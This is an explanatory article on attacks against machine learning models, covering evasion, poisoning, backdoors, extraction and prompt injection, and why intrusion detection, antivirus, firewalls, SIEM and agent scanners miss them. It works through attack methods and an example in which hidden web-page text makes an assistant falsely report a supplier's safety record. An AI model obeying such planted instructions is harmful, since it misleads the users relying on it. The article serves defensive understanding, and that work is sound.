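# Why attacks on machine learning models get past security tools, and how they reach real-world use

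## What is an attack on a machine learning model, and what do security tools look for?

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Spam filters, face recognition, fraud checks on card payments and chatbots work this way. An attack on a machine learning model makes it give a wrong or harmful output, and the attacker often needs only an email, a picture or a question of the kind the system accepts every day. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, counted more than 11,000 papers in the field from 2021 to July 2024 on a single preprint server. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued their report, a taxonomy, as voluntary guidance so that machine learning and security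 specialists would use the same words for the same attacks.

Most organisations monitor their computers with security tools designed for other threats, in which someone breaks into a machine, runs a malicious program on it, or exploits a bug in its code.

### How a model turns an input into a decision

To build a spam filter, for example, developers collect emails that people have labelled as spam or legitimate and run a learning algorithm over them. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how much each feature of an email counts, to minimise the model's errors on these training examples. The developers then test the model on labelled emails that were not in the training set, because the purpose of a model is to generalise to new data, as *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) explains.

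Suppose a toy filter has three features, and training has given them these weights: plus 2 for the word "winner", plus 1.5 for a sender to whom the recipient has never written, and minus 1 for a greeting that contains the recipient's name. An email with all three features gets a sum of 2.5. A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1, here about 0.92. Somebody has to choose the threshold at which the filter acts. If it is 0.9, this email goes to the junk folder. Real filters use far more features, or a neural network that learns its own features, but they also turn an input into a score and use the score to choose an action.

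Large language models, the models behind chatbots, also learn from examples. Their developers first train them to predict the next fragment of text in a very large collection of writing, and then to give answers that people prefer. Because they produce text rather than a category, NIST's taxonomy treats them as "generative" systems, separate from "predictive" ones such as the spam filter.

In practice a model is one component of a larger system, so causing a wrong score is only part of a successful attack. Other software prepares the model's input, such as by resizing an image or extracting features from a file, and further software or a person acts on its output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake login pages that steal passwords) in which several image classifiers examine logos, login forms and the general look of a page. The system blocks or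 allows a page automatically when the resulting score is clear, and passes uncertain pages to human analysts. Facebook's defence against spam has more stages. Before classifying the content, it checks whether a script is performing the action, whether the account obtained its access legitimately and whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. A response component then chooses between removing the post, banning the user, showing a test that only a human should pass, or waiting. Some inputs never reach a model because an ordinary rule has already dealt with them.

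### Evasion, poisoning, extraction and prompt injection

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. As in other areas of computer security, an attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it produce wrong results, or get private information out of it. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds the goal of misuse, which means getting round the owner's restrictions on the system's outputs.

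In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a model in use so that the model gets it wrong, though the input keeps its real meaning or function. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A spammer facing the toy filter might write "w1nner" in place of "winner". People still understand the word, but the filter no longer detects it and doesn't add its weight of 2. The sum falls from 2.5 to 0.5, the score drops to about 0.62, and the email reaches the inbox. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against simple spam filters in 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. The alteration can also be physical. Vassilev and colleagues cite an experiment in which black and white stickers on road signs caused a sign classifier to fail.

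In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the data the model learns from. This can also happen after the product's release, since many systems keep learning from the data they receive. Around 2016, according to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail in several attempts to corrupt its spam classifier so that their later malicious emails would get through. In a more selective variant, called a backdoor, the attacker adds training examples that all carry a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, and a false label. The trained model behaves normally until it receives an input with the trigger.

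Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. For example, if a website charges a fee to estimate a used car's price from photographs, a competitor could submit thousands of photographs, record the estimates, and train its own model on the pairs. The taxonomy cites work showing that exact extraction is impossible, and that producing even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive in the formal sense. An approximate copy may still be good enough to sell, and an attacker can also use it to prepare evasion attacks in private.

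Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models. The company that builds a chatbot writes standing instructions for it, and the software joins these to the user's message and any documents the task requires. Vassilev and colleagues attribute many of the security problems of such applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Text that should only be data can then work as an instruction. The injection is direct when the attacker is the user, for example a customer who tells an airline's chatbot to disregard the airline's rules and print its confidential instructions. It is indirect when a third party has placed the text in a web page, email or file that the model processes for someone else, often making the user the victim.

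The taxonomy also covers other attacks, including ways to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It explicitly excludes attacks on the platform, such as breaking into the server on which a model runs. These may do great damage to an AI system, but Vassilev and colleagues leave them to conventional cybersecurity.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. Researchers assume this mainly to test how a system holds up against the worst possible opponent. The assumption is more realistic when a developer has publicly released the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can use only the model's inputs and outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters.

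An attacker with only black-box access can still use a query attack or a transfer attack. In a query attack, the attacker submits an input, observes the answer, changes the input slightly and tries again. If the service returns a score, the attacker can estimate which changes push the score in the desired direction. If it returns only a verdict, the search is harder but still feasible, and according to the taxonomy, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, builds an adversarial example against it with full access, and then uses that example on the real target. This can work because models with the same task tend to learn overlapping decision boundaries, the surfaces at which a model's answer changes.

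Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces that exist for normal use. Apruzzese and colleagues give reasons to think that even black-box attacks assume too much about many deployed products. A spammer whom Facebook blocks usually cannot tell which layer of the defence blocked them, and identical posts may get different responses. To observe the phishing detector's output, an attacker would have to subscribe to the company's product, fetch the phishing page through it and wait for the page to appear on a blocklist. In a laboratory set-up, by contrast, every query gets an immediate answer.

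### Vulnerabilities, exploits, patches and CVE entries

Much of the vocabulary of conventional security work concerns mistakes in code. A vulnerability is a weakness in software or in its design or configuration that lets someone do what the system's rules should forbid. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a record in a public catalogue that gives a known vulnerability a unique number, a short description and usually a list of the affected products and versions.

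Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, illustrates all four. It was in OpenSSL, a widely used library for encrypting internet traffic. One feature of the library let a computer check that a connection was still alive by sending a short message, stating its length and getting the same message back. The vulnerability was that the library did not compare the stated length with the real one. The exploit was a message that overstated its length, which made a server reply with up to 64 kilobytes of its memory, possibly including passwords. The patch added the missing check. With the catalogue number, CVE-2014-0160, administrators could find out whether they were running an affected version, and makers of security products knew exactly which flaw to look for.

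### What each security tool observes

Security tools need something observable to work on. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (2007), by Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell, defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network for signs of possible incidents, meaning violations of security policy or imminent threats of them. NIST retired an unfinished draft revision, explaining in 2022 that the comments it had collected no longer fitted current technologies and threats, but the guide's basic distinctions remain useful.

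Security tools differ in where they are placed and what sets off an alert. Radack (2007), in *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems*, NIST's summary of the guide, describes network-based systems, which analyse traffic, typically at the boundary between two networks, and host-based systems, which monitor a single machine. One way to trigger an alert is signature detection, which compares events with patterns of known threats. Scarfone and Mell give simple examples: a remote login attempt under the administrator's name, an email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe", and a log entry whose code means that someone has switched off auditing. If the attacker renames the attachment "freepics2.exe", a signature for the old name no longer matches.

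Anomaly detection first records normal activity, a step that NIST calls baselining, and then flags significant departures from it. It does not need a pattern of a known attack. If an office computer that usually sends a few megabytes a day uploaded several gigabytes one night, it would set off an alert. An employee's change of working hours might also set one off. The glossary entry *Anomaly Detection*, from the security vendor Abnormal AI, describes false alarms as inherent in the method. Scarfone and Mell write that no intrusion detection system can eliminate both false alarms and missed attacks, and that reducing one usually increases the other.

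Antivirus software examines files such as programs on a disk, downloads and email attachments. Traditionally it looks for byte patterns from known malware, and many products now also watch what a file does when it runs or score it with a machine learning classifier. Endpoint monitoring covers the behaviour of a whole laptop or server. It uses data similar to what Radack lists for host-based systems, including running processes, file access, system logs and configuration changes. A typical trigger is a suspicious sequence of events, such as a word processor starting a command-line program that then contacts an unknown server.

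A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website or online service and responds to those that look like known attacks on web software. The classic example is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a badly written application executes them. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection because in both cases the system treats data as instructions. A firewall can recognise SQL injection partly because SQL has a fixed grammar, whereas an injected prompt can be any sentence in any language.

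Finally, many organisations collect the records of all these tools in one place, using software usually called security information and event management (SIEM). It links entries from different sources, so that fifty failed logins on one machine, a successful login on another and a large download an hour later appear as a single incident. It can only analyse what the other systems have logged.

Security and machine learning specialists use the word "evasion" differently, which causes confusion. For Scarfone and Mell, it means changing the format or timing of malicious activity to disguise it from the monitoring tool while keeping its effect on the target. For example, an attacker might encode text in a way that the target can decode and the tool cannot. In an evasion attack on a model, the disguise changes the output of the model itself. The two meanings coincide only when the monitoring tool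 is a model.

### A web page with hidden text

Suppose an employee asks the company's AI assistant, a web application on one of the company's servers, to summarise a possible supplier's website. Someone has added a paragraph to the site in white text on a white background, so visitors can't see it. It instructs any AI system to report that the supplier has passed every safety inspection, which is untrue. The assistant's software fetches the page, strips out the formatting and passes all the text, including the hidden paragraph, to the language model. The model follows the instruction and includes the false claim in its summary.

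The network intrusion detection system records an ordinary connection to a website that matches no signature and carries no unusual volume of data. Antivirus software finds no malware because the page contains only text. On the server, the endpoint monitor logs the process that always fetches pages for the assistant, and that process starts no other program and changes no settings. The web application firewall has inspected the employee's request, a harmless sentence asking for a summary. The SIEM system receives a few routine entries and has nothing to correlate. No CVE entry covers the event, because every line of conventional code did what its programmer intended. The employee reads that the supplier has passed every inspection and sees no alert or error message to suggest otherwise.

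## How does exploiting a learned decision boundary differ from exploiting a software bug?

The hidden paragraph on the supplier's website worked even though none of the code was faulty. Exploiting a software bug relies on a mistake that a programmer made at a particular place in a program, whereas exploiting a decision boundary relies on where training happened to put that boundary, and an attacker can often find a weak point by calculation.

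### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training a model and attacking it use much the same mathematics. During training, an algorithm computes the loss, a number that is low when the model's output is close to the correct label and high when it is far off, and adjusts the parameters to lower it. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. If f is the model, x the original input, y its correct label and δ the change, the attacker looks for the δ that

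maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and to x + δ still doing what x did.

Here L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. The main tool for solving the problem is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each input feature increases. Software for training neural networks already computes gradients for the parameters, and it can compute them for the input in the same way.

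In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) started from a malicious sample and minimised the classifier's score within a maximum distance from the original. They pushed the score as low as possible because a defender could catch a sample just under the threshold by moving the threshold slightly. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) instead searched for the smallest change that makes an image classifier return a label of the attacker's choice. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it.

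*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an attack that computes the change to the input, δ, in a single step: δ = ε · sign(gradient). Every feature moves by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. On a standard collection of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the range from black to white, people could still read the digits, but one type of neural network misclassified 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, changing pixels by the smallest step an ordinary image file can store was enough to alter a classification.

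### A worked example with 10,000 pixels

Suppose an online marketplace uses a model to block photographs of knives. Each photograph has 100 by 100 greyscale pixels, so the model receives 10,000 features, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel by its own weight, which is either +0.01 or -0.01, then adds up the results and blocks the photograph if the total is above zero. One seller's photograph scores +2, so the site blocks it.

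The seller, who in this example knows the weights, darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.03 and lightens every other pixel by 0.03, or about 8 of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003, but 10,000 of them lower it by 3. The score falls from +2 to −1, so the site publishes the photograph.

Now suppose the seller changes every pixel by the same 0.03 as before, but tosses a coin to decide whether each one goes up or down. Most of the effects on the score then cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03, so the score will typically end up between 1.97 and 2.03. To reach zero, it would have to move by about 67 standard deviations.

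Goodfellow and colleagues showed that with n features, an average weight of size m and a step of ε, the calculated change shifts the score by ε·m·n. Random changes shift it by roughly ε·m·√n. With only 100 pixels and the same weights, the calculated change would move the score by 0.03, too little to affect the decision.

### What testing misses, and how outsiders find it

The marketplace's model could do very well on fresh labelled examples, and it would also look robust if the developers added random noise to the photographs. Both results would be correct, but a random sample has practically no chance of containing a failure that requires 10,000 pixels to change in a coordinated way.

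Training on random noise doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks on noisy digits as a control, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of adversarial examples. Random tests also miss many software bugs, but a reviewer may notice a missing check by reading the code, whereas someone reading the marketplace's 10,000 weights would see nothing out of place.

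A transfer attack can work by the same arithmetic. Suppose the seller doesn't know the weights, trains a substitute model on other photographs, and gets the sign of the weight right for 85% of the pixels. The 8,500 correct changes lower the score by 2.55 and the 1,500 wrong ones raise it by 0.45, for a net drop of 2.1, which is still enough. If the two models agreed on fewer signs, the seller could compensate by changing each pixel more, but the change would be more visible.

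Biggio and colleagues tested this by training substitutes on 100 files each, a fifth as many as the target had learned from, using labels the target had assigned. The resulting attacks succeeded almost as often as attacks made with full knowledge of the target. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of the field, describes how attackers can also use a substitute against a model that has no usable gradient, such as a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions.

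If the marketplace returned scores, the seller could use a query attack to learn the sign of each weight by changing one pixel at a time. This would take about 10,000 queries, though practical methods need fewer because they change many pixels at once. If the site returns only "published" or "blocked", the seller first has to find a photograph close to the boundary, where a small change can flip the verdict. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) lists these two variants as score-based and decision-based attacks.

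### When the altered file must still run

A small enough change to a photograph leaves its meaning intact. In a program, one wrong byte may stop it from running, while a megabyte of data that it never reads does not affect its behaviour. Researchers therefore distinguish the feature space, the lists of numbers a model works with, from the problem space, the actual files, emails and web pages those numbers represent. The gradient gives a direction in the feature space, but the attacker has to deliver a working object in the problem space.

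Biggio and colleagues built such a limit into their experiment on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. Their classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing an object from a PDF is likely to corrupt the file, but adding one is easy, so the researchers let the attack only raise the counts. Even so, five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear classifier set to flag 0.5% of harmless files by mistake.

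A limit of this kind makes the attack harder. If the seller could only darken pixels, and half the weights were positive, the step of 0.03 would shift the score by 1.5 and the photograph would stay blocked. The seller would need a step of more than 0.04. Other limits are harder to get round. One addition to a file may change several features at once, and some feature calculations have no simple inverse, so the attacker may not know which file, if any, would produce the desired feature values. Biggio and colleagues suggest altering the real object a little at each step and recomputing its features. They also point out that a malicious file must still contain a working exploit, which the defender can look for.

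*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) objects to the formula's other condition, the limit ε on the size of the change. Researchers like small changes because they make the mathematics tractable. But a person who has permission to write to a file can usually change it as much as they like, and has no reason to stay within the limit.

### Why adversarial examples exist

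Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples work because neural networks are too close to linear. When Szegedy and colleagues published their earlier results, some researchers had suspected that networks were too irregular, with adversarial examples scattered through the input space in tiny pockets. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, so the arithmetic of the knife photograph also applies to them. As evidence, Goodfellow's team moved an image steadily along the direction of the attack and found one continuous stretch of wrong answers. Broad regions of this kind would also explain transfer, since a second model with a slightly different boundary would probably get many of the same points wrong. Averaging the answers of twelve separately trained networks hardly helped, as the group still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial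 examples aimed at it.

They also tested a radial basis function network, a type of model whose confidence falls as an input moves away from what it has learned. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial examples, but with an average confidence of only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. This fits the linear explanation, which the researchers acknowledged does not account for every error. Linearity can't be the whole cause, because decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers do not compute one large weighted sum, yet *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) lists both among the models vulnerable to adversarial examples.

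*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted by then, but proposed a different one based on the angle of the boundary. Real photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel combinations. A boundary that separates the classes correctly on that sheet will do well in tests, whatever direction it takes elsewhere. If the boundary leans close to the sheet, a short step off the sheet is enough to cross it.

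A third explanation, prominent since 2019, is that the cause lies in the data. Photographs may contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that do correlate with the label. A model can use these patterns to classify photographs accurately, but an attacker who alters them changes its answer. Different models would learn the same patterns, which again would explain transfer. Mathematical results also show that, in a broad family of accurate classifiers with very many features, classifiers are with high probability both robust to random noise and vulnerable to calculated changes.

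The accounts overlap but have different implications for defence. If the angle of the boundary causes the weakness, better training might correct it. If the cause is in the data, developers would have to stop models from using patterns that are useful but invisible, and would probably lose some accuracy. The experts also disagree on whether adversarial examples look unusual, which would make them easier to filter out. Goodfellow and colleagues described them as lying where natural data rarely occur. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*, an article about NIST's taxonomy, reports that they may come from the same distribution as the training data, which makes detection inherently difficult.

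### Bug and boundary compared

Heartbleed broke a simple rule that a reply must not contain more than the message it returns. A classifier has no such rule for individual inputs. Its developers specify its behaviour through labelled examples and an acceptable error rate, and the marketplace's model can satisfy both and still publish the altered photograph. Spring and colleagues suggest treating the acceptable rates of false alarms and misses as the security policy. An attacker would violate it by submitting inputs that are otherwise rare. No single wrong answer breaks such a policy, and security analysts are not used to policies of this kind.

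The flaw in OpenSSL was also in one place in the source code, where a comparison was missing. The weakness in the marketplace's model is spread across its weights, each of which contributes 0.0003 to the attack. Deleting one weight would change almost nothing, and deleting thousands would ruin the model.

A software exploit usually works on the affected versions of a program and fails on the others, while researchers mostly report success rates for adversarial examples. An adversarial example may stop working when the owner retrains the model, or it may work on a competitor's product that shares no code with the target. When Goodfellow and colleagues retrained a network to resist attack, the new network misclassified 19.6% of the adversarial examples built on the old one, and the old network misclassified 40.9% of those built on the new one.

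The closest equivalent to a patch is adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. This cut one network's error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but an administrator would hardly consider a software bug fixed if almost one in five known attacks still worked. When the retrained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%. Adding the missing check to OpenSSL took nothing away from legitimate users, whereas the article in Infosecurity Magazine reports a frequent trade-off between a model's robustness and its accuracy.

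Proving that a repair works is even harder. An engineer can read the corrected code in OpenSSL and confirm that every request passes through the check. A proof is also possible for the marketplace's linear model. If every pixel changes by less than 0.02, the score falls by less than 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, so the photograph stays blocked. For large neural networks, formal verification takes so much computation that few developers use it. Researchers usually attack the model instead and count how often the attacks fail. In *Wild Patterns*, a lecture on twenty years of the field, Biggio (2025) emphasises that a failed attack does not show that no adversarial example exists.

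Biggio's lecture includes a case from malware detection. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive evasion strategy got half of the malicious PDF files past a linear detector, but only 0.025% past a nonlinear one. They had no rigorous explanation for this robustness. A year later they used the gradient method of Biggio and colleagues to show that nonlinear detectors were vulnerable too. Biggio also describes how he and others re-tested several published defences with corrected attacks. In one case the model's accuracy on attacked inputs fell from 94% to zero.

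Disclosure customs also differ. A researcher who finds a software bug often tells the vendor first and publishes once a patch is ready. In machine learning, according to Spring and colleagues, researchers tend to publish without warning anyone. They often could not identify everyone affected anyway, because companies rarely reveal which algorithms their products use.

### Does a CVE entry fit?

In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle new flaws, issued a vulnerability note on classifiers trained by gradient descent. This standard method of training neural networks repeatedly adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. CERT/CC described the problem as a vulnerability in the algorithm itself. Its examples of possible impact included false transcripts of speech, glasses frames that make face recognition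 misidentify the wearer, and road stickers that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. Known attacks took from seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware.

The usual format for such notes fit the subject poorly. CERT/CC notified no vendors, because the note concerned no particular product, and left the severity metrics blank. It knew of no specific practical solution, and recommended adversarial training together with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model.

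The definition is also too strong. Read literally, it implies that an attacker can change the label with an arbitrarily small alteration, but in the knife example no change below 0.02 per pixel is enough. The mention of gradient descent is questionable too, because the seller's attack depends on the weights and would work just as well if the marketplace had found them by another method. Decision trees are also vulnerable, and they are not normally trained by gradient descent.

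Spring and colleagues, three of whom had helped write the note, checked whether it could have an entry under the CVE rules. The organisations that assign CVE numbers have wide discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. If there is no secure way to implement a specification, the rules call for a single entry covering all its implementations. One precedent is the entry for a design weakness in MD5, an algorithm for computing digital fingerprints of files. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so Spring and colleagues concluded that, under a literal reading of the rules, the note should have one entry.

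Many CERT/CC analysts still preferred to list the problem in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general types of flaw that already had an item on adversarial inputs. They worried that an algorithm has no owner who could repair it and that some models never receive input from attackers. Many organisations also require staff to promptly fix every flaw that has a CVE number, which is impossible when no fix exists. When Spring and colleagues tried to score the severity, they got the maximum, 10.0, because scores are based on a reasonable worst case and the same entry would cover a car that crashes. They suspected that the scoring system was at fault.

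They then considered giving entries to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two widely available object detectors. An entry for a specific model allows more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, because deceptive patterns are harder to make for them. But every known model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open entry.

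At least one real case resembles a software bug. CVE-2019-8760 concerns Apple's Face ID, and Apple said it fixed the issue by improving its machine learning models. The product had an owner who could ship a better model, and users could learn from the catalogue entry which update they needed. Conventional bugs in machine learning libraries, such as memory errors in Google's TensorFlow, also have an owner who can ship a fix, and they readily get CVE numbers. A weakness shared by nearly all models, with no owner and no patch, fits better as a category in CWE.

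### Language models receive instructions and data together

Prompt injection doesn't require a calculated change. The hidden text about the supplier was ordinary sentences, and its author didn't need to know anything about the model's parameters. Vassilev and colleagues compared this kind of attack to SQL injection. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers the comparison dangerous. The NCSC published his post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, in December 2025.

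Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The developer writes a database command with a marked gap for the visitor's text, and the database treats whatever fills the gap as a value. If a visitor types a complete command into the name field of a form, the database looks for a customer with that name. According to the post, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, largely because of better defaults.

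A language model has no equivalent of the gap. The company's standing instructions, the employee's question and the supplier's web page all reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). Developers can put tags around outside text, train the model to prioritize genuine instructions, or scan for suspicious content. David C expects such measures to make attacks harder, but they add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways.

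David C proposes a different comparison, with the "confused deputy". This is a program that has more privileges than its user and can be tricked into using them on the user's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models inherently confusable. Developers should therefore limit what the system can do through conventional code whose behaviour doesn't depend on the model. Under one simple rule he cites, a model reading text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. An assistant that reads emails from strangers would then have no access to tools that those strangers aren't allowed to use.

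His argument concerns current language models and does not prove that every future design must share the weakness. He writes only that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. Progress is also harder to measure for language models than for image models. A researcher can check whether a change to an image within a given ε altered its label, but Biggio considers the security of language models ill-defined because there is no clear definition of how they should behave.

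### How much of the problem is ordinary bad design?

If a company lets a language model read strangers' emails and gives it a tool that can send confidential files, a security engineer could fairly blame the company if those files leaked. On this view, many failures attributed to the peculiarities of machine learning are familiar design faults, such as excessive privileges or a missing check on a program's output. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as on the model. CERT/CC likewise holds that machine learning tools need layers of protection, as other software does. An ordinary bug can even do more harm than an adversarial example, for instance by letting an attacker overwrite all the features in a model's memory, including those from other people's data.

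The argument is strongest for systems in which the model triggers an action. Removing the file-sending tool prevents the leak, even if the model still follows a stranger's instructions. The argument is weaker where the model's answer is itself the product. The assistant that summarised the supplier's website only had to read a public page, and the marketplace's model only had to sort photographs, so restricting their privileges will not correct the false summary or the wrong score. Their owners can, however, add a second check or a human reviewer.

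## Why do intrusion detection and other standard tools miss these attacks?

The seller's altered photograph and the supplier's hidden paragraph pass through systems that security tools monitor. Each tool examines particular records, such as those of network connections, files or running programs, and the attack looks like normal use in those records.

Few researchers have tested conventional security products against attacks on models. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which covers prompt injection and tampered software tools but not evasion, extraction or training-data poisoning. The argument that security products miss those last three attacks is based mainly on what the products can record.

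### What each tool records

The comparison uses four examples. In the evasion case, the seller uploads the altered photograph of a knife. In the poisoning case, a spammer opens a few hundred webmail accounts, sends them advertisements containing the word "winner" and marks each one "not spam". The provider trains its next filter on such clicks, so that filter gives "winner" less weight as a sign of spam. In the extraction case, a competitor pays the used-car website for thousands of price estimates and trains its own model on them. The prompt injection is the hidden text on the supplier's web page.

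| Tool | Evasion | Poisoning | Extraction | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion detection | An upload of normal size | Ordinary emails and clicks | Many connections, notable only if they come fast | A connection to an ordinary website |
| Antivirus | A valid image without malicious code | Emails without malicious attachments | Valid photographs of cars | A text page without malware |
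| Endpoint monitoring | The usual image program at work | The usual training job at work | The usual model server, perhaps busier | The usual assistant process, unless the assistant can run programs |
| Web application firewall | A well-formed upload | Well-formed clicks | Well-formed requests, which may exceed a rate limit | The employee's harmless question |
| SIEM | One successful upload | Separate entries, possibly months apart | A high request count, if the site logs it | Routine entries from the other tools |

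Most web traffic is encrypted, so a network intrusion detection system at the edge of a company's network can read where a connection goes and how much data it carries, but not the photograph or text inside. Some companies decrypt traffic there to inspect it, but in these four cases they would find an ordinary-looking photograph, some clicks, a series of paid requests and a web page.

A photograph of a knife contains no malicious code for antivirus software to find. (Some antivirus products use machine learning, and an attacker can aim an evasion attack at those products.) Endpoint monitoring on the marketplace's server records that the image program opened a file, did some computing and wrote a result, which is also what it records for a photograph of a lamp. These records are more useful when the attacked model can run programs, because a wrong decision may then cause unusual activity on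 the machine.

The company's assistant fetches the supplier's page with an outgoing request, and the hidden text arrives in the response, so the web application firewall in front of the assistant never receives it. When an attacker types an injection directly into a chatbot, the firewall receives the text, but its ordinary rules don't check for instructions aimed at a model. The internet company Cloudflare offers this check as a separate feature, which its documentation lists as a paid add-on. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a score from 1 to 99 that customers can use in their firewall rules, with low scores for likely injections.

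### Signatures need a stable pattern

After discovering the seller's photograph, the marketplace could write a signature for that exact file, but the seller could easily get around it. Changing all 10,000 pixels lowered the score by 3, but a drop of just over 2 is enough, so the seller needs to change only about 6,700 pixels and could choose a different set for each upload. A signature broad enough to cover all these files would have to describe what they have in common, which is that they look like knives and get a low score from this model.

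Signatures work much better against conventional web attacks such as SQL injection, which have to follow a fixed grammar. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), the open-source firewall ModSecurity, with a widely used set of rules, caught 113 of 117 attack requests but also flagged 15 of 75 harmless ones. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) compares prompt injection with another conventional attack, cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to other visitors' browsers. Cross-site scripting exploits the syntax of injected code, whereas prompt injection works through the meaning and context of ordinary language.

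King and colleagues measured how much rewording matters in attacks on AI agents, which are language models that software allows to act, for instance by running commands, opening files or sending web requests. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which each tool gives the model a description of itself. An attacker who tampers with a tool can hide instructions in that description. The researchers tampered with real tools, ran an agent with them and checked the descriptions with a scanner from Cisco. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of 1,140 other sessions, so it did no better than guessing.

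Its rules looked for fixed phrases from published attacks, such as "this tool", and the researchers had worded their instructions differently. A bigger problem was that 52 of the 82 tampered versions left the description unchanged, so no list of phrases could have caught them. In those versions, the attackers' code ran inside the tool, for example to secretly copy requests to a log.

The figures need caution because the researchers wrote the attacks themselves and ran the scanner without its optional language-model analysis. Some of the 1,140 other sessions also contained a tampered tool that had no effect, so some of the false alarms may have been correct warnings about the tool. Even so, a scanner of this type has nothing to inspect when the injection arrives in a web page, a file or the user's own message, as it did in about half of the study's 4,047 sessions.

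### The harm depends on the model's parameters

The malicious Heartbleed message's stated length didn't match its actual length, so a tool that could read the message could detect the attack without knowing anything else about the server. The altered photograph has no such mismatch, and its pixel values are all valid. It gets past the marketplace's filter only because of how those values combine with that filter's 10,000 weights, so a filter with different weights might block it.

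Giving the security tool a copy of the marketplace's model would not help on its own, because the copy would produce the same score of -1 and let the photograph through. The tool would need independent evidence of what the photograph shows, such as a person's judgment or a second model that doesn't make the same mistake. It would then have to recognise knives, which was the marketplace's original problem, more reliably than the marketplace did.

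### Normal and malicious agents trigger the same rules

A security tool that does watch actions on the machine may raise alarms over harmless activity as well as attacks. King and colleagues applied the default rules of Falco, an open-source program that watches Linux servers for suspicious behaviour, to recordings of the system calls made during their agent's sessions. System calls are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file, start another program or use the network. The rules raised at least one alarm for every attack, but also in every harmless session.

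Falco's default rules are written for servers that do the same few things all day, where starting a command shell, reading a sensitive file or creating a hidden one is suspicious. The agent in the study did all three as part of its normal work. The rule for hidden files fired in 99.9% of harmless sessions and in all malicious ones. Counting how many different rules fired in each session hardly helped to tell the two apart.

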